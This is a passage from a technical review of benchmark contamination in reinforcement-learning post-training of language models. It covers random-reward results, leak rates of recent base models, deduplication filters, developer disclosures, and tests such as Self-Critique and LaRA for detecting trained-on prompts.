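Shao and colleagues offer a different explanation for their results, based on the model's use of code. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. RL with random rewards increased the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which recall of stored answers can't explain.

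Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards favour code because clipping in GRPO favours what the model already tends to do. Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With the usual setting, an update stops pushing a probability up once it is 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, and since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never limits its increase. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

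Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result. In their runs with the same model, turning clipping off often improved the score, and leaving it on could lower the score. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. Random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, with clipping off and before training broke down. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model that may have had the same leak did not gain as much. They conclude that contamination can't be the cause.

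That conclusion is too strong. Chen and colleagues themselves write that both the base model and the teacher of their Llama model show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama model is not a clean counterexample. A smaller model may also have memorised less. Their explanation is that a strong model produces few wrong rollouts for random rewards to reinforce. If n of G rollouts are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. With 16 rollouts, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when two are correct, so the average loss alone can't explain why strong models benefit more than weak ones. The formula also describes how much harm random rewards do, so it doesn't explain where an improvement would come from.

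Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without a leak. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pre-training, and tested them on computer-generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, which can't have leaked. For a version from early in the last phase of pre-training, which uses more task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. But the results were very uneven. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that phase, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 in only three.

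Another experiment used random tokens in place of the RL questions but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Since training contained no real questions, the successful runs can only have learned to respond better to such instructions in general.

These results may not conflict with those on RandomCalculation. The models and problem types differed, and an effect that appears strongly in half of the runs is easy to miss when there are only a few. *Checking the Checkers (2026)*, a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. For Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, the evidence for a leak is strong, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recall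 and how much from format or habits such as writing code.

### More recent models and tests

Leaks also occur outside the Qwen family. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating (2026)* tested four recent open base models on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after its answer. A test question counted as leaked if it was not in the prompt but the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer.

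| Base model | GSM8K leaked | HumanEval leaked | MATH-500 leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 0% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Marking every leaked question wrong moves the ERNIE model from first place to last, but this overcorrects, since the model could have solved many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowers its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. By this measure, 19.9% of the questions didn't leak, and the model answered about 86% of those correctly (17.2/19.9), compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If both groups are equally hard, the leak added about 5 points to its score, not the 74 that the adjustment removes. The true figure could be higher,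 because the model may have trained on questions that it didn't write out. For the same reason, the zeros for MATH-500 don't rule out a leak.

A small advantage before RL can also grow later, as it did with the planted leak. Anyone who reports a GSM8K gain from running RL on the ERNIE model would therefore need to show a similar gain on questions that can't have leaked.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory (2026)* compared the gains from RL on public and private problems for a model with 7 billion parameters. RL raised the model's average accuracy over five attempts by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of physics problems adapted from public sources, and by 5.7 points on a private test. If RL had mainly improved recall of leaked solutions, the gains should have been larger on the public problems than on the private test. The public scores could still be contaminated,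 because a leak that inflated them equally before and after RL would not affect the gains.

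## Finding overlap in the data and in the trained model

A team with access to its training data can search it for repeated prompts and test questions, but the results depend on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Outsiders usually have only the trained model, and tests that use a model's behaviour to infer which prompts were used in RL are only somewhat more accurate than guessing.

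### One problem and three altered copies

Suppose the SFT data contain the clips problem in these words: "Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in total?" The RL data contain three altered copies. The first has an extra space between two words. The second reads "In April, 48 friends each buy a clip from Natalia, and in May she sells half that number. What are her total sales?" The third has 52 friends instead of 48.

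The simplest check compares hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Identical texts always give the same number, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Comparing hashes is fast even for millions of prompts, but it misses all three copies. Removing extra spaces before hashing would catch the first copy but not the other two.

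Many filters instead look for runs of words, often 13 words long, that two texts share. The original has 22 words, so it contains ten runs of 13. The extra space leaves all ten intact because the program splits the text into words first. Changing 48 to 52 breaks the five runs that include the number, but the other five still match. The number of runs broken depends on where the change falls. "Half" is the tenth word and belongs to all ten runs, so changing it to "twice" would leave no match. The reworded copy shares no run longer than two words with the original.

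Embedding models can find reworded copies. They turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. All three copies would probably score high, but so might a different problem about selling clips, so developers often use embeddings only to pick candidates. A person or a language model then decides which ones match.

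| Altered copy | Hash | Shared run of 13 words | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra space | Missed | Found | Found |
| Reworded | Missed | Missed | Probably found |
| 52 friends | Missed | Found | Probably found |

### What 0% overlap means in the Lean experiment

Su and colleagues used SHA-256 to remove duplicates from their data. They needed to do this because 15–20% of Leanabell-Prover, one of their four sources, duplicates material from two of the others. For the run with 0% overlap, they also removed new prompts that matched the SFT data. If they used the same hash for this, reworded or reformatted problems would have stayed in. "0%" would then mean only that no prompt repeats exactly, and some of the "new" problems may have been familiar to the model. If anything, this would make the measured effect of overlap too small.

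Su and colleagues removed duplicates before they added answers to the prompts that ask for a value, so some duplicates could also remain. If a question appeared both with and without its answer, the two versions would have different hashes during deduplication but could become identical once the answer was added.

A small sample would show how much this matters. One could take 500 of the new prompts, use embeddings to find the five closest SFT prompts for each, and have a language model judge which of the 2,500 pairs are equivalent. If 5% of the sampled prompts had an equivalent in the SFT data, the standard error would be about one percentage point.

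A filter for test questions would also be easy to add. *MathForm* (2026) trains the same base model, Qwen3-8B, for the same task, and drops any training example that shares 13 consecutive words with a test problem. This filter would remove a Putnam problem copied word for word, but not a reworded one.

### How many altered copies a filter finds

Nobody knows which items in a real training set are disguised copies, so developers have to test their filters on copies they make themselves. NVIDIA did this in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its filter, run on all SFT and RL data, uses shared runs of words and embeddings to find training examples that may match each test question. Claude Opus 4.6 then labels each pair and rates from 0 to 4 how important it is to remove the training example. The labels that can lead to removal include "method leakage", where two problems need the same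 method and differ only in surface details or numbers. The clips problem with 52 friends would fit that description.

NVIDIA altered every question from two tests in 13 ways, each at four strengths. The tests were Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has long task descriptions for agents that work at a command line, and GPQA Diamond, which has hard multiple-choice science questions. For some of these changes, the table gives the percentage of altered questions that the whole filter matched to their originals.

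| Change | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Extra spaces | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| Reworded | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translated | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Made more general | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words left out | 67.1 | 55.3 |

On Terminal-Bench, matching runs of words alone found 26% of the altered questions, embeddings alone 61%, and the language model alone 88%. The thresholds for these figures were strict enough that none of 731 questions from a different test counted as a match. Some of the misses hardly matter, since a question that has lost most of its words may no longer reveal anything about the original. None of the 13 changes replaced only the numbers, so the results don't show how the filter handles that case.

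In its real data, NVIDIA found matches for a quarter of the MATH-500 problems. Some were Chinese translations, and some of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The RL prompts for agents contained Terminal-Bench tasks almost word for word, with set-up instructions in front and different file paths. The filter removed these cases, but it can't find a leaked answer that appears without its question, because it compares only problem statements.

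Loose matching can also remove harmless data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that matching against tests removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.4%) in one multilingual SFT set, and that most of these were false positives. No other SFT set it lists lost more than 1.4%.

### Equivalent problems in an open corpus

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive search for disguised test questions in an open corpus. They searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its pre-training data. They counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. They found duplicates of 76% of the test problems from Codeforces and all of those in MBPP. None of the published filters they ran on the duplicate pairs removed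 more than 6.5% of them.

The definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each zero as +1 and each one as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same standard algorithm solves both. Of the Codeforces duplicates, 63% were different problems with the same algorithm, and only about a quarter were copies or paraphrases in the same language. Learning a standard algorithm and applying it to a new problem is close to what most people mean by generalisation. Other MBPP problems, such as finding the volume of a sphere, are so basic that any large collection of code will contain a solution.

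The share of test problems with a duplicate is also sensitive to errors by the language model that judged the pairs. The model examined up to 100 candidates per problem from each dataset. If it wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, about the rate Spiesberger and colleagues measured, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false duplicate. They had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce these errors. When they looked only at the closest match for each problem, 90% of MBPP problems still had a duplicate, but only 28% of Codeforces problems did.

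A typical MBPP problem had dozens of duplicates, so filters that examine a fixed number of matches can miss most of them. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, removed the five training problems most similar to each test problem from its SFT and RL data. This removes five harmless problems if a test problem has no duplicates, and leaves most of the duplicates in if it has 50.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether such duplicates raise scores. They used MuSR, a test in which the model solves murder mysteries, and wrote four new versions of each of 125 mysteries. They replaced 5% of a 10,000-example SFT set with these 500 versions, then tested on 125 other MuSR mysteries that had not been duplicated. After ten epochs, three models trained with the duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on these mysteries than models trained on the clean set.

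Spiesberger and colleagues call this a natural level of contamination because they estimate about four duplicates of each MBPP problem per 10,000 training examples. But they found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data, so making one example in 20 a MuSR-style mystery is far from natural for that test. The experiment also used only SFT. RL might produce a smaller effect, since test questions in RL data have raised scores less than those in SFT data.

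The search also found exact copies. The RL data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. The developers have since corrected this. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the leaked puzzles. That is plausible, but the rise is only about two standard errors, and RL without the puzzles might have produced a similar rise.

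### What developers disclose

People who can't search the training data depend partly on what developers say they removed. Spiesberger and colleagues compiled these disclosures for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. For eight of the models, developers describe only text matching, based on exact copies, substrings or runs of words. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check but doesn't explain it.

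Some more recent reports state that the filter also covered RL prompts, as NVIDIA's does. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes running the same filter, based on word runs and embeddings, on the SFT data and every set of RL prompts, and acknowledges that it can't rule out all leaks. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how models depend on one another, lists random-reward controls among the checks for leaks in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a separate group of models trained without SFT. No filter on the training prompts would reveal a leak through validation data. The audit notes that a configuration file for one of NVIDIA's earlier models uses a version of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, for validation during RL, while NVIDIA reports LiveCodeBench scores as results.

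A disclosure may also cover only certain benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched its data for questions from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. Matches were rare, appearing in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, but someone who later evaluates the model on one of the other 190 benchmarks can't assume that its questions are new to the model. The search also can't find paraphrases or translations, as the paper acknowledges.

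Some leakage is inevitable even after filtering, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also checks the model's answers on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. It has Claude compare each fix with the reference solution and score from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the model memorised the fix.

### Why tests for memorised text work poorly after RL

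Most tests for leaked data check whether the model gives a text an unusually high probability. This makes sense for pre-training and SFT, since both directly raise the probability of fixed texts. If a model's SFT data included the written solution to the clips problem, the model will probably give "48/2 = 24" a higher probability than an equally good solution in other words.

In RL, the model trains on its own rollouts. An outsider who suspects that a particular problem was among the training prompts has no copy of those rollouts to test. The outsider can have the model write a new answer and measure its confidence, but RL tends to make a model more confident even on problems it wasn't trained on.

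Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, proposed a test that instead measures how hard it is for the model to leave its usual line of reasoning. They call it Self-Critique, and it has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most probable token, and the tester records the entropy at each token.
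2. The model sees the question again along with its first answer, and the instructions ask for a different solution. The tester records the entropies again.
3. The tester calculates how similar the two sequences of entropies are. A high similarity suggests that the question was in the RL data.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, with the shorter one padded with zeros at the end, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. If the answers have 200 and 250 tokens and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 200/250, or 0.72. The idea is that RL has rewarded one route to the answer so often that the model keeps to it even when asked for another.

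### How well Self-Critique works

Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA to measure the accuracy of such tests on models whose training questions are known. They put half the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into a set of about 46,000 maths problems and ran RL on it. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzles, Knights & Knaves and SAT, putting some in the RL data and generating new ones for comparison.

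The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trained-on question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three trained-on questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two new ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the trained-on question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

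| Model and test method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights & Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best earlier method | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, perplexity | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, best earlier method | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
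| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Self-Critique | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

(The best earlier method is Recall, which measures how the probability of a text changes when unrelated text precedes it.)

Each AIME figure comes from 15 trained-on and 15 new problems, so its standard error is about 0.1, and no single AIME result is conclusive. Self-Critique's consistency is more convincing, as it stays above 0.6 in every column for both models. It also reached about 0.6 on Knights & Knaves with a smaller Qwen model after training with each of three RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. The method needs only a model's outputs and the probabilities of its top few tokens, so outsiders could use it on a closed model whose developer provides those probabilities.

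An AUROC of 0.70 is still too low to identify individual leaked questions. Suppose that 100 of a test's 500 questions were in the RL data, and that the scores of the leaked and new questions follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of new questions, the method would flag about 18 of the 100 leaked questions and 20 of the 400 new ones, so more than half of the flagged questions would be new.

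Testing a whole set of questions would be much more informative than testing one. If a tester compared 100 leaked questions with 100 new ones of the same kind, the average scores would differ by about five standard errors. But the new questions must match the suspect ones in everything except whether the model has trained on them, and such questions are hard to find for a public test.

Leaks before RL also interfere with detecting overlap in the RL data. When Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set to the RL data, Self-Critique detected the overlap better on questions that showed few signs of having leaked in pre-training.

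### Looking inside the model

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked for traces of RL prompts in the model's internal activations. For each question, they had a language model write similar questions, and then replaced key information in all of them with blanks. They took three measurements at every layer:

- how far the activations move when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions
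- how closely the direction of that movement matches the average direction for the similar questions
- how much the activations vary between different wordings of the blanked question

The researchers expected trained-on questions to show larger movements, a closer match in direction and less variation between wordings than new questions. They compared each measurement with its typical value for questions known to be new, then averaged the three over all layers to get the final score.

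Gwak and colleagues tested this on three published models whose RL data are public. For each model, they compared 30 problems from its RL data with the 30 problems of AIME 2026. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | Perplexity | Self-Critique | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| LIMR | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Olmo | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

LaRA was the best of these on two models, but on Olmo it was close to chance. The standard error is about 0.07, so only its result on LIMR is clearly better than chance.

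Even that result is hard to interpret, because the two groups of problems differ in more than their use in RL. The trained-on problems are older and may have been in the pre-training text, whereas AIME 2026 did not exist when the developers trained the models. Perplexity should be nearly useless for detecting RL data, as it was in RL-MIA, but here it reached 0.68 and 0.73 on two models, which suggests that this difference matters. LaRA may partly be detecting exposure during pre-training, or differences in style between the two sources.

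Gwak and colleagues also continued RL on LIMR, using 1,000 problems that included the same 30. If LaRA's score reflected exposure during RL, detection should have become easier, but the AUROC went from 0.80 to 0.72 after one epoch and 0.81 after two. On Eurus it rose from 0.63 to 0.70, but that increase is within the margin of error. LaRA also needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

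### A negative result does not clear a model

RL can also hide a leak from an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods in their experiment with test questions in the SFT or RL data. Just after SFT, several methods detected the leaked questions to some extent, with an average AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. A method that assumes knowledge of what the training data look like reached 0.89. The signs of the leak were weaker after a later RL stage.

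However, the scores stayed inflated after RL without test questions. The Qwen model whose SFT data had contained test questions still scored 5.0 points higher on average than the one with clean SFT data. For Llama, the difference was 6.3 points. RL can therefore make a leak harder for the tests to detect while leaving most of its benefit to the scores intact.

RL can weaken the evidence that detection methods look for, so the test questions may still have been in a model's training data even if a method finds nothing after RL. Where developers publish the checkpoint from before RL, outsiders can test that too.
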